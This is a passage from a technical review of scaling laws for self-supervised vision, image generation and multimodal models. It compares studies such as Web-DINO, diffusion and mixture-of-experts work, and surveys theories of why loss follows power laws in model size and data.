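After one pass through the images, CLIP's scores largely stopped rising once the model reached 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO's average score kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of model size, and it passed CLIP's at 5 billion. Web-DINO improved most on visual detail and reading text, although CLIP remained ahead on reading. When the largest Web-DINO was trained on 8 billion images instead of 1 billion, most of its scores levelled off after 2 to 4 billion, but its reading score kept rising until it matched CLIP's. MAE, trained on the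 same images, also improved with size. It scored higher than Web-DINO on reading text but lower on the other kinds of question.

It is surprising that a model with no captions can learn to read. Fan and colleagues suspected that it learned from the signs, labels and documents in web pictures, so they used another AI model to select pictures that contained text. They then trained models with 2 billion parameters on 2 billion pictures each, counting repeats:

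| Model | Training pictures | Average | General questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all | 53.0 | 72.2 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | all | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | the 50.3% with any text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 40.4 |

A model trained without captions on about 26 million selected images, repeated roughly 77 times, beat CLIP at reading text in images, with some loss on general questions. This is strong evidence that CLIP's advantage in reading did not depend on captions alone. It doesn't show that training without captions is better, because the team did not train CLIP on the same selected images, which might have improved it too.

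### Do captions or pictures alone scale better?

In Fan and colleagues' comparison, training on images alone scaled better than CLIP, since Web-DINO kept improving at model sizes where CLIP had stopped. But they matched the number of images and not the amount of compute, and DINOv2's method uses more compute per image than CLIP because it processes several crops of each one. Fan and colleagues also kept the standard training settings at every size, and better settings might have helped the larger CLIP models.

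Training with captions still seems to take less compute to reach a given score. At the same resolution, the largest Web-DINO averaged 55.2 after 8 billion pictures, while SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP with about 400 million parameters in its image network, averaged 56.3 after 45 billion. Multiplying parameters by pictures suggests that SigLIP 2's image network took about a third as much training compute, even before counting Web-DINO's extra crops, and it needs far less compute to run. This comparison is less controlled because the two models' training data differed.

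A model trained only on images can't do zero-shot classification by itself, but it is often better than a model trained on images and text at tasks that depend on where things are. On a linear test of scene labelling, the largest Web-DINO model scored 42.1, and the best public CLIP model trained on data from the same source scored 38.0. DINOv2, at a higher resolution, scored 49.0 with less than a sixth of Web-DINO's parameters.

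Both approaches still involve language. The 2 billion images came from a collection assembled for training CLIP, and Fan and colleagues left less curated collections to later work. The evidence therefore supports dropping captions from the training objective, but not choosing the images without them.

### When more parameters or more pictures don't help

The gains from size disappear if the dataset is too small. Fan and colleagues also trained Web-DINO on ImageNet alone, with 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters, and the larger models did no better on questions about pictures or on a linear probe. In 2026, Sunagad and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet at several sizes. A model with about 300 million parameters scored 80.4% on a linear probe, but one with 1.1 billion scored only 75.7%, despite three times as many passes over the data, and was no better at matching parts of objects. The original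 DINOv2 model also has 1.1 billion parameters, but it was trained on 142 million pictures and scores 86.5% at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

Sunagad and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfitted. The longer training may have made this worse, and they report only one run of that size. ImageNet can be large enough for a billion-parameter model, since the largest model in the study by Xie and colleagues was also the best after fine-tuning. With 140 million images, even much larger models can improve. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) introduces a method called JEM, which improved with each increase in size, from 300 million to 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and beat DINOv2 at all three sizes.

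For developers with little compute, the choice of method may matter more than size. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) compared several methods using the same network design, source videos and 80,000 training steps for each. DINOv2's method did best overall. Adding a video version of MAE improved classification and scene labelling, but made the model worse at tracking objects and estimating camera position.

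Training on more images can also make a model worse. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) used iBOT, a method related to DINO, to train models on random subsets of seven image collections. They compared training on 51 million satellite images with training on a random 1.5% of them. Both runs processed 200 million images, counting repeats, which meant about four passes through the full set and about 270 through the subset. When they classified new images by finding the most similar labelled ones, average accuracy was 92.2% with the subset and 89.1% with the full set. With a trained linear classifier, the difference was only 0.8 points.

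Satellite collections contain many views of the same places, which could explain why extra pictures add little, but not why they would do harm. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that some combinations of pictures interfere with learning, but they have not shown this directly. The law that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed for repeated text can't describe the result, because under it a repeated example is never worth more than a fresh one. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore added a term that combines the number of unique pictures with the number of repeats. This improved predictions for longer runs on three of the collections, including the satellite images.

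ImageNet showed the opposite pattern once training was long enough. A model trained on half of ImageNet was 0.9 points ahead of one trained on all of it after 20 million images, counting repeats, but 4.7 points behind after 100 million. A developer who used only short runs to decide how many images to collect would therefore have chosen the smaller set.

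## Scaling laws for generating images and for training on images and text together

Unlike SimCLR and DINO, models that generate images have a training loss that researchers can compare across model sizes. Researchers can therefore run the same kind of sweeps as for text, and the loss falls along similar smooth curves. They disagree about how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more images, partly because an image "token" can be anything from one pixel to the output of another trained network.

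### Power laws beyond text

In 2020 Henighan and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token in images, videos, captioned images and mathematics problems. They shrank about 100 million web images to 32 by 32 pixels or smaller and used three tokens per pixel, one for each colour. For video, a separate network first compressed each frame into 256 codes. In every case, the part of the loss above the estimated floor fell as a power of compute C:

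| Data | Tokens per sequence | Fall with 10 times the compute | Growth of best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 | 192 | 35% | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 | 768 | 31% | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 21% | C^0.65 |
| Images with captions | 3,200 | 29% | C^0.70 |
| Video, 16 frames | 4,096 | 28% | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 512 | 32% | C^0.69 |

For 8-by-8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the estimated minimum loss of 602 nats per image. According to the fitted curves, coming within 1 nat of the minimum would take about 1,900 petaflop-days at that resolution, roughly half of GPT-3's compute. At 32 by 32, it would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days.

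When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their models of 32-by-32-pixel images to classify ImageNet pictures, the classification error kept falling with model size, even where the generative loss had almost levelled off. They concluded that the last small reductions in loss can carry much of the information about what a picture shows.

They also measured how much a picture helps a model predict its caption. A 32-by-32 pixel picture lowered the caption's total loss by about 8 nats. The best models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so this reduction was about equal to their loss on two or three words.

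### The flaw in the early advice

In all these domains, the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7, close to the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. Henighan and colleagues were surprised by the agreement and advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models.

The estimates shared a flaw with the early work on text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, point out that Henighan and colleagues used losses from partway through long runs to estimate what shorter runs would achieve, which makes extra parameters look more valuable than extra data. Henighan and colleagues also left embedding parameters out of N and did not correct for oversized batches. These choices had distorted the results for text more than the unfinished runs did. Nobody has separated these causes for the image experiments, as was done for text.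 If the same bias affected every domain, it could have made the domains look more alike than they are.

### Predicting the next pixel

Yan and colleagues returned to the approach of OpenAI's iGPT, with one token per pixel, and used IsoFLOP sweeps to find the best model sizes. They trained on Google's JFT-300M collection. At each of three resolutions, they compared seven network designs for each of five compute budgets, for 105 runs in total.

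For 32-by-32 images, the model size that gave the lowest loss for a compute budget C grew as C^0.55, and the number of training pixels grew as C^0.45. The best ratio was more than 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. At these ratios, an image model with 100 million parameters would need at least 40 billion pixels, or about 39 million images, whereas a language model of the same size would need about 2 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how little a single pixel conveys. A brown pixel could belong to a cat or a car, whereas the word "cat" implies fur and whiskers.

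The best split of compute (C) between model size and data also depended on the task. For classification, tested with a linear probe, model size should grow as C^0.56 and data as C^0.44. For generation, the model filled in the bottom half of a picture, and the team scored the results by Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. The exponents for generation were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.

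According to the paper's abstract, the data needed for generation grows three to five times faster than for classification, but these exponents imply a much smaller difference. With ten times the compute, the number of pixels would grow 3.2-fold for generation and 2.8-fold for classification. The abstract's range does fit the projected amounts of data. At 10²⁴ operations, the team projects that generation would need 16.4 billion pictures, four times the 4.1 billion needed for classification.

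Resolution had a larger effect. These are the exponents for model size:

| Resolution | Pixels per image | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

At higher resolutions, a developer should put more of any extra compute into a larger model. Yan and colleagues suggest that the need for new pictures grows more slowly because a detailed picture also contains the information in its smaller versions. The 32-by-32 classification exponent is 0.53 here and 0.56 in the first experiment, which used fewer model sizes. A difference of a few hundredths between two studies may therefore mean little.

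The team tested its predictions with five times the compute of the largest 32-by-32 sweep. It predicted 46.39% accuracy on ImageNet and observed 46.41%. For generation, it predicted a Fréchet distance (lower is better) of 244 and observed 240.

Its longer forecast is much less certain. By extending the trend to 10²⁴ operations, almost 3,000 times the compute of the test run, Yan and colleagues project 84.9% accuracy for a model with about 81 billion parameters trained on half a billion 64-by-64 images. The projection assumes that accuracy rises by 11.1 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, accuracy would exceed 100% at 10²⁶ operations, so the trend must flatten before then. MAE already reaches similar accuracy with about a two-thousandth of the projected compute.

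### Diffusion models need more data, but not faster growth

Most image generators use diffusion. During training, a network learns to remove random noise mixed into pictures. It can then turn pure noise into a picture over many steps. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained text-to-image diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. A separate network compressed each picture of about 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens.

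The lowest loss came at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for text. But model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute (C^0.5), as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. Image models therefore need more data than language models at every size, but their data doesn't need to grow faster than the model. *Chimera* (2026) also reports nearly equal growth for image diffusion, with model-size exponents of 0.505 and 0.481 from two estimation methods. For video, the exponents were 0.564 and 0.555.

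Chickering and colleagues found that training on twice the recommended number of tokens per parameter raised the loss by less than 0.5% at the same compute, while training on too few did much more harm. The best ratio depended on the measure. Features for classification were best with fewer tokens per parameter than gave the lowest loss. Two scores that compare generated pictures with real ones, FID and KID, were best when data grew faster than the model, whereas CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was best when the model grew faster than the data.

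### One model for text and images

A model that learns text and images together has a single parameter count, even if the best size for text differs from the best size for images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch, using next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. They represented the images as features from a frozen SigLIP 2 image network.

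For dense models, the best amount of text grew as C^0.53 and the best amount of image data as C^0.63. The corresponding exponents for model size were 0.47 and 0.37. Dividing each data exponent by its model exponent shows how much data a model of a given size needs:

$$D_{text} \propto N^{0.53/0.47} \approx N^{1.13} \qquad D_{image} \propto N^{0.63/0.37} \approx N^{1.70}$$

The ratio of image data to text therefore grows as about N^0.57. If the two amounts are in balance for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 100 billion needs 14 times as much image data relative to text, and one with a trillion needs 51 times as much. A developer would have to either give the model too few images or train it on far more text than is compute-optimal.

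Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, reduce this conflict. Tong and colleagues used models in which one in 16 experts was active for each token. Such a model can hold more knowledge about language without doing more computation per token, so its active part can grow more slowly and more of the extra compute can go into training on more text. When only active parameters are counted, the data exponent for text rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the image exponent barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. By the same calculation as before, a hundredfold increase in active parameters would raise the need for image data relative to text about 5-fold instead of 14-fold.

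The way these models used their experts fits this explanation. In a model with 256 experts per layer, far more experts specialised in text than in images, although training encouraged the model to use all the experts equally.

### Adding audio

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters on text, images and audio. They converted all three into discrete tokens and used next-token prediction throughout. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to each kind of data m:

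$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left(N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right)^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left(D_m^{r}\, e^{\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k \to m} h_k}\right)^{\beta_m}}$$

Here h is the share of training tokens from each kind of data, and D_m^r is the number of tokens after a discount for repetition. The constant c measures how much capacity a kind of data loses by sharing the model, and v measures how much one kind of data helps or hinders learning from another. With one kind of data and no repetition, the formula reduces to the original.

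As training compute C increases, model size and data should grow equally for text and images, each as C^0.50. For audio, model size should grow as C^0.62 and data as C^0.38. Sharing a model with other kinds of data also hurt audio the most. When a kind of data made up a tenth of the training tokens, the model performed on it as if it had 66% of its parameters for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio.

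The audio result conflicts with SODA, an earlier study of dense models, which found exponents of 0.37 for model size and 0.58 for data. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their mixture-of-experts models and cleaner recordings may explain the difference. The first explanation is doubtful, since Tong and colleagues found that moving to mixture-of-experts models shifted the balance for text towards more data, not larger models.

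The formula predicted losses well in three runs that were not used to fit it and that were larger or used a different mix of data. Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss of a model that had first trained only on text and then mostly on images and audio.

### Repeated pictures and recordings

To measure the value of repetition, Khandelwal and colleagues trained models on 5 billion unique image or audio tokens up to five times. They used the same kind of curve as Muennighoff and colleagues had used for text. The constant R*, which sets how slowly repeats lose value, was 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio, compared with 15.4 in the earlier study of text. The fitted curves give these values for each pass, relative to fresh data:

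| Pass | Images | Audio | Text (earlier study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% | 97% |
| 3 | 23% | 43% | 91% |
| 4 | 9% | 24% | 85% |
| 5 | 3% | 14% | 80% |

Training on a set of images five times helps a model only about as much as training once on twice as many different images. The team concluded that after two passes, developers should use further compute for new data or a larger model.

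The comparison with text is not entirely fair, because the text figures come from dense models, and Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster on repeated text too. Repetition does much less harm when the aim is to learn features. MAE was trained on ImageNet for 1,600 passes, but random cropping and masking made each pass different, and researchers judged the model by its accuracy rather than by how well it predicted new images.

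Khandelwal and colleagues used the law to plan a 15-trillion-token run for a 120-billion-parameter model, giving equal weight to text, images and audio. The best plan went beyond two passes, repeating the images 2.6 times and the audio 5.3 times. This is consistent with the fitted curve because the example fixed the model size and the supply of unique images and audio, so the only other use for those tokens was more text. The plan already included nearly 10 trillion text tokens, and adding more would have lowered the average loss even less than another pass over the audio.

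### Do text and images interfere with each other?

In the fit by Khandelwal and colleagues, text and images each made the other harder to learn. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens reduced the value of the text by about 5%. Images interfered even more with audio, while audio had no reliable effect on text or images. When the team separated image captioning from image generation, text helped captioning but hurt generation.

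Other experiments found less conflict. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and another on the same amount of text, with video added. The second model predicted web text slightly better. Adding captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, which they attribute to captions differing from ordinary web text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved both image generation and answers to questions about images, while training on image generation had little effect on language.

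One possible reason is that the models share parameters differently. Tong and colleagues' standard model and the one in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* have separate feed-forward layers for text and images. Khandelwal and colleagues' models had only 16 experts in each layer, shared by text, images and audio. The comparisons also differ, because adding text to a fixed set of images lengthens the training run.

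### Why the image exponents disagree

| Study | How images enter the model | Training on images | Model exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | pixels, 32 × 32 | next pixel | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Chickering and colleagues | compressed, continuous | diffusion | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | SigLIP 2 features | diffusion | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | SigLIP 2 features | diffusion | 0.36 | 0.64 |
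| Khandelwal and colleagues | discrete tokens | next token | 0.50 | 0.50 |

How images are represented explains part of the disagreement. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next frames of a video game. When their tokenizer turned each frame into 256 tokens, the best model size grew as C^0.49. With a larger tokenizer that produced 540 tokens per frame, it grew as C^0.62. Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised the resolution. More tokens per image seem to favour larger models, and a compact representation seems to favour more data. This could help explain the low model exponent that Tong and colleagues found, since the SigLIP 2 network they used already does much of the object recognition. But Tong and colleagues did not fit separate exponents for different representations, so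 this remains a guess.

The training objective affects how much data a model needs. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares objectives on text alone and finds that the best diffusion model for a given compute budget has 3.4 times fewer parameters than the best next-token model. By the 6ND estimate, it would train on 3.4 times as many tokens, so its ratio of tokens to parameters would be almost 12 times higher. Diffusion could therefore account for much of the tenfold gap between image diffusion and language models. Diffusion can't explain the high ratio for pixels, because Yan and colleagues used next-token prediction.

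Diffusion doesn't explain the fast growth in image data that Tong and colleagues found, either, since Chickering and colleagues also used diffusion and found equal growth. On text, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that model size should grow faster with diffusion than the published laws for next-token models recommend. Using experts doesn't explain much of the result either, since it changed Tong and colleagues' image exponents by only 0.01.

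The studies of joint training also report different model exponents for text, for which they all use next-token prediction. Tong and colleagues found 0.47 for dense models and 0.41 for mixture-of-experts models, and Khandelwal and colleagues found 0.50. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, got about 0.65 with mixture-of-experts models that received images as continuous patches, without a pre-trained image network. Their exponent for data that combined images and text was also high, falling from 0.69 to 0.62 as they raised the amount of this data from 10% to 30% of the amount of text.

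The images are unlikely to be the reason for the high text exponent. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports a text exponent of 0.649 for training with images and 0.645 with padding in their place. Both fall to 0.578 when the same runs are analysed using their training curves instead of IsoFLOP sweeps. This drop of about 0.07 is larger than the 0.05 gap that remained between the text and image exponents in Tong and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models.

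Wu and colleagues also excluded embedding parameters from their count, which raised the exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' work. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' results favor larger models, but they did not report how their exponents would change if those parameters were included. None of these studies varied the representation, objective and architecture one at a time on the same images, so the difference between Tong and colleagues' 0.37 and Wu and colleagues' 0.62 or more still has no tested explanation.

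## Theories of why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why loss followed a power law. Researchers have since proposed several. Most explain the power law by the structure of the training data, and some recent ones by the network. The main way to test a theory is to compare the exponents it predicts with measured ones.

### Cutting the data into smaller pieces

A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 30,000 dimensions, but photographs of cats differ in far fewer ways that matter, such as pose and lighting. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional surface on which such data lie. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that its dimension, d, sets the exponent for model size. Their argument treats training as approximating a smooth function on the manifold:

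1. Take a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into small cubes with sides of length s. This makes s⁻ᵈ small cubes, and the number of parameters, N, grows in proportion.
2. Approximate the function by a constant in each small cube. The error is proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s².
3. Use a sloping plane in each cube instead. Only the function's curvature is left over, so the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴.
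4. Since s shrinks as N to the power −1/d, the loss falls as

$$L(N) \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Step 3 suits networks that use ReLUs, a common component, because these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. The amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value scales with the same exponent as squared error.

Halving s cuts the loss 16-fold. This takes four times as many cubes in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. A function with a simple structure can be easier to learn, so the exponent is at least 4/d.

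Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea with random "teacher" networks that had 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' final layer, and found it was close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. The relationship also fitted well for a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

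Language models did not match an exponent of 4/d, where d is the dimension. Their size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the smallest GPT-2 gave a measured dimension of at least 90. With d = 90, the minimum exponent is 0.044, at which doubling a model's size would cut the loss by 3% instead of the observed 5%. The theory allows the larger exponent because 4/d is only a minimum, but that also means it can't predict the exponent. The method of measuring d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

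### When variance or resolution limits the loss

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data, D. As examples fill the manifold, the distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks as D to the power −1/d, which again leads to an exponent of about 4/d. They call this regime resolution-limited. It applies when either model size or data is effectively unlimited and the loss depends on how finely the other covers the manifold.

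In the variance-limited regime, one resource is fixed and the other is already plentiful. For example, a small model with abundant data approaches the best loss it can reach at its size. The remaining gap exists because the training set is a random sample, and it shrinks as 1/D, so the exponent is 1 for any smooth enough problem. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this on several datasets and network designs, using models with about 1,000 parameters trained on far more than 1,000 examples. They also found that for very wide networks trained on about 100 examples, the gap shrinks as 1 divided by the width.

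The resolution-limited prediction of 4/d held in teacher-student experiments, but the match was unclear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, whereas adding noise to the images changed it strongly. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on their labels, which is relevant to learning without labels.

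*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, considers the resolution-limited regime more relevant to leading models, because developers keep increasing both size and data. Some researchers also use the formula to infer the dimension from a measured exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of 0.54 for models of molecules and infers a dimension of at least about 7.4. That calculation assumes the theory is right, so it doesn't test the theory.

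### What linear regression can explain

Both regimes appear in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the i-th strongest feature contributes an amount proportional to i to the power −(1 + a). A model that captures the N strongest features is left with the sum of the rest:

$$L(N) \propto \sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+a)} \propto N^{-a}$$

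When a model has unlimited features and D training examples, its loss falls with the same exponent, a, as D grows. Bahri and colleagues show that, for smooth functions, a is proportional to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the manifold.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds of exponent occur together. Loss falls with the resolution-limited exponent as the bottleneck resource grows, and adding more of the other resource closes a remaining gap with an exponent of 1. The weakness of these models is that their features are fixed, whereas a language model learns its features during training.

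### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the smooth surface with a list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often different skills are needed follows a power law.

Suppose a fraction 0.61/k² of all examples require the k-th most common skill, which gives 61%, 15%, 7% and so on. An example adds 1 nat of loss if the model lacks the required skill and nothing otherwise. The model learns a skill once the training set contains 100 examples of it.

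| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.081 | 13% |
| 1 million | 77 | 0.0078 | 1.3% |
| 100 million | 779 | 0.00078 | 0.13% |

The fiftieth skill appears in about one example in 4,100. With 400,000 training examples, the model fails every time it needs that skill, and with 420,000 it succeeds every time. But learning it lowers the average loss by only 2%. As the model learns more skills, the individual drops in loss become too small to see, and the average loss follows a smooth curve, falling to about a tenth when the data increases a hundredfold.

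In general, if the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k to the power −(α + 1), the loss of a model with n skills exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n to the power −α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. Rare skills need disproportionately more data, so the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(α + 1). In the example, α is 1 and the data exponent is 1/2.

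Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of this kind with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents matched the theory less well. With α at 0.4, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was about 0.45 because the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. It proposes an alternative theory, based on how modern optimisers behave, in which the exponents for training steps and model size are equal.

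For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models, and they left out a seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it broke the trend. The theory then predicts that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.08. They grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by which parameters each would change in training, and treated each group as one skill. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. The team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave −1.1 on the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, so the test could have missed a large disagreement. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of all at once, which the theory can explain only by assuming that these tokens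 depend on many skills.

The published exponents are a harder test of the theory, which requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size. Michaud and colleagues took some encouragement from DeepMind's Chinchilla fit, where the data exponent was smaller. But in Epoch AI's corrected version of that fit, the data exponent is slightly larger, at 0.366 compared with 0.348 for size.

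The skill and manifold accounts may be two cases of one theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model of how clusters form in data. Depending on its settings, the model either yields the power-law distribution of subtasks that Michaud and colleagues had to assume or leads to the manifold account.

### More features than dimensions

A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, as lists of a few thousand numbers. The length of these lists is the model's width, m. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, the model could store only m features. In superposition, it stores more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which causes some interference between features.

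Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* with a toy network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. With weak superposition, the network keeps roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. The loss depends on how often the dropped features occur, much as in the skills account, and follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

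With strong superposition, the network keeps every feature and the loss comes from the overlaps between them. Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least about 1/1,000, and in 2,000 dimensions it is at least about 1/2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves this part of the loss. The result held whether feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly, as long as the frequencies were not too uneven.

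In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between the vectors for different tokens shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss above its floor fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. For the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88. This is a closer match than the manifold theory achieved for text, but wider models are usually deeper too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. The toy network also lacks the transformer layers that process a passage.

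### Does the text set the exponent?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, go further and argue that the exponents for current language models are the same whatever the text. Their formula, for a model of width m and depth ℓ, is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

The data term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, because it slows learning as predictions become confident. The depth term assumes that layers make similar corrections whose errors average out. The number of parameters N is about 12m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, width and depth both scale as the cube root of N, so the size exponent is 1/3, the same as the data exponent. Both exponents are close to Epoch AI's corrected figures for Chinchilla. In this theory,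 changing the training text changes the constants but not the exponents.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* reaches the opposite conclusion. Its derivation uses two measurements of the text. The correlation between tokens n places apart fades as n to the power −β, and uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n to the power −γ when the model has n tokens of context. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1 divided by the square root of D, so real ones are detectable only up to a distance of D to the power 1/(2β). Putting that distance into the second measurement gives

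$$L - L_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by AI, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the curves of small transformers, with no constants adjusted to fit them. This is the strongest quantitative success among these theories, although the team needed trained models to estimate γ.

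These exponents are well below 1/3, but the two theories describe different situations. The text-statistics theory concerns models limited by a shortage of data, whereas Liu and Gore derive their data exponent from the number of training steps in a single pass over the data. The theories still conflict on whether different text should change the exponent.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, provide evidence against both extremes. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. These data contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed power laws in model size and dataset size, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. Power laws fitted the loss much better than exponential curves did. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data do not. When the researchers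 trained on progressively simpler imitations of real text, the size exponent changed steadily while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The change is evidence against a universal size exponent, though Liu and Gore claim one only for large, well-trained models.

### A scaling law for contrastive learning

Most of this theory concerns predicting a target, whereas SimCLR and CLIP learn by matching pairs. *Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) extends the linear-regression approach to matching. In its model, two views of the same thing share a hidden signal, and each adds its own noise. A single matrix of weights replaces the two deep networks and scores how well the views match. The model uses only the M strongest directions in each view.

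The loss above its floor has three main parts: signal in the directions the model can't represent, error from incomplete training, and noise from having too few pairs. The missing signal falls as a power of M. The noise differs from that in ordinary regression, where a model learns one direction at a time. A matching model learns how each direction in one view relates to each direction in the other, so ten directions per view make 100 combinations, and each can pick up noise. With longer training, the model learns more combinations, so the loss can eventually rise unless the number of pairs also grows.

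The theory also predicts how best to divide a compute budget. In one case it covers, the noise in each direction falls as the inverse square of that direction's rank. Ten times the compute should then go toward about 2.8 times as many pairs, 2.3 times as many training steps and a representation only 1.2 times as wide.

On artificial data, the error from unseen directions fell with a slope of −2.01, against a predicted −2.00. The error from incomplete training fell with a slope of −0.86, against a predicted −0.91. The artificial data followed the theory's assumptions, so these results check the derivation but don't show whether CLIP follows the theory. The theory also leaves out sampled wrong candidates and training in small batches, which real contrastive methods use.

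### Why the exponent could change at larger scale

These theories make smooth loss curves less surprising. If improvement comes from many small gains, such as dividing a manifold more finely or learning rarer skills, the average loss should fall smoothly even when individual abilities improve unevenly. But each theory predicts a constant exponent only while some property of the data or the network stays the same.

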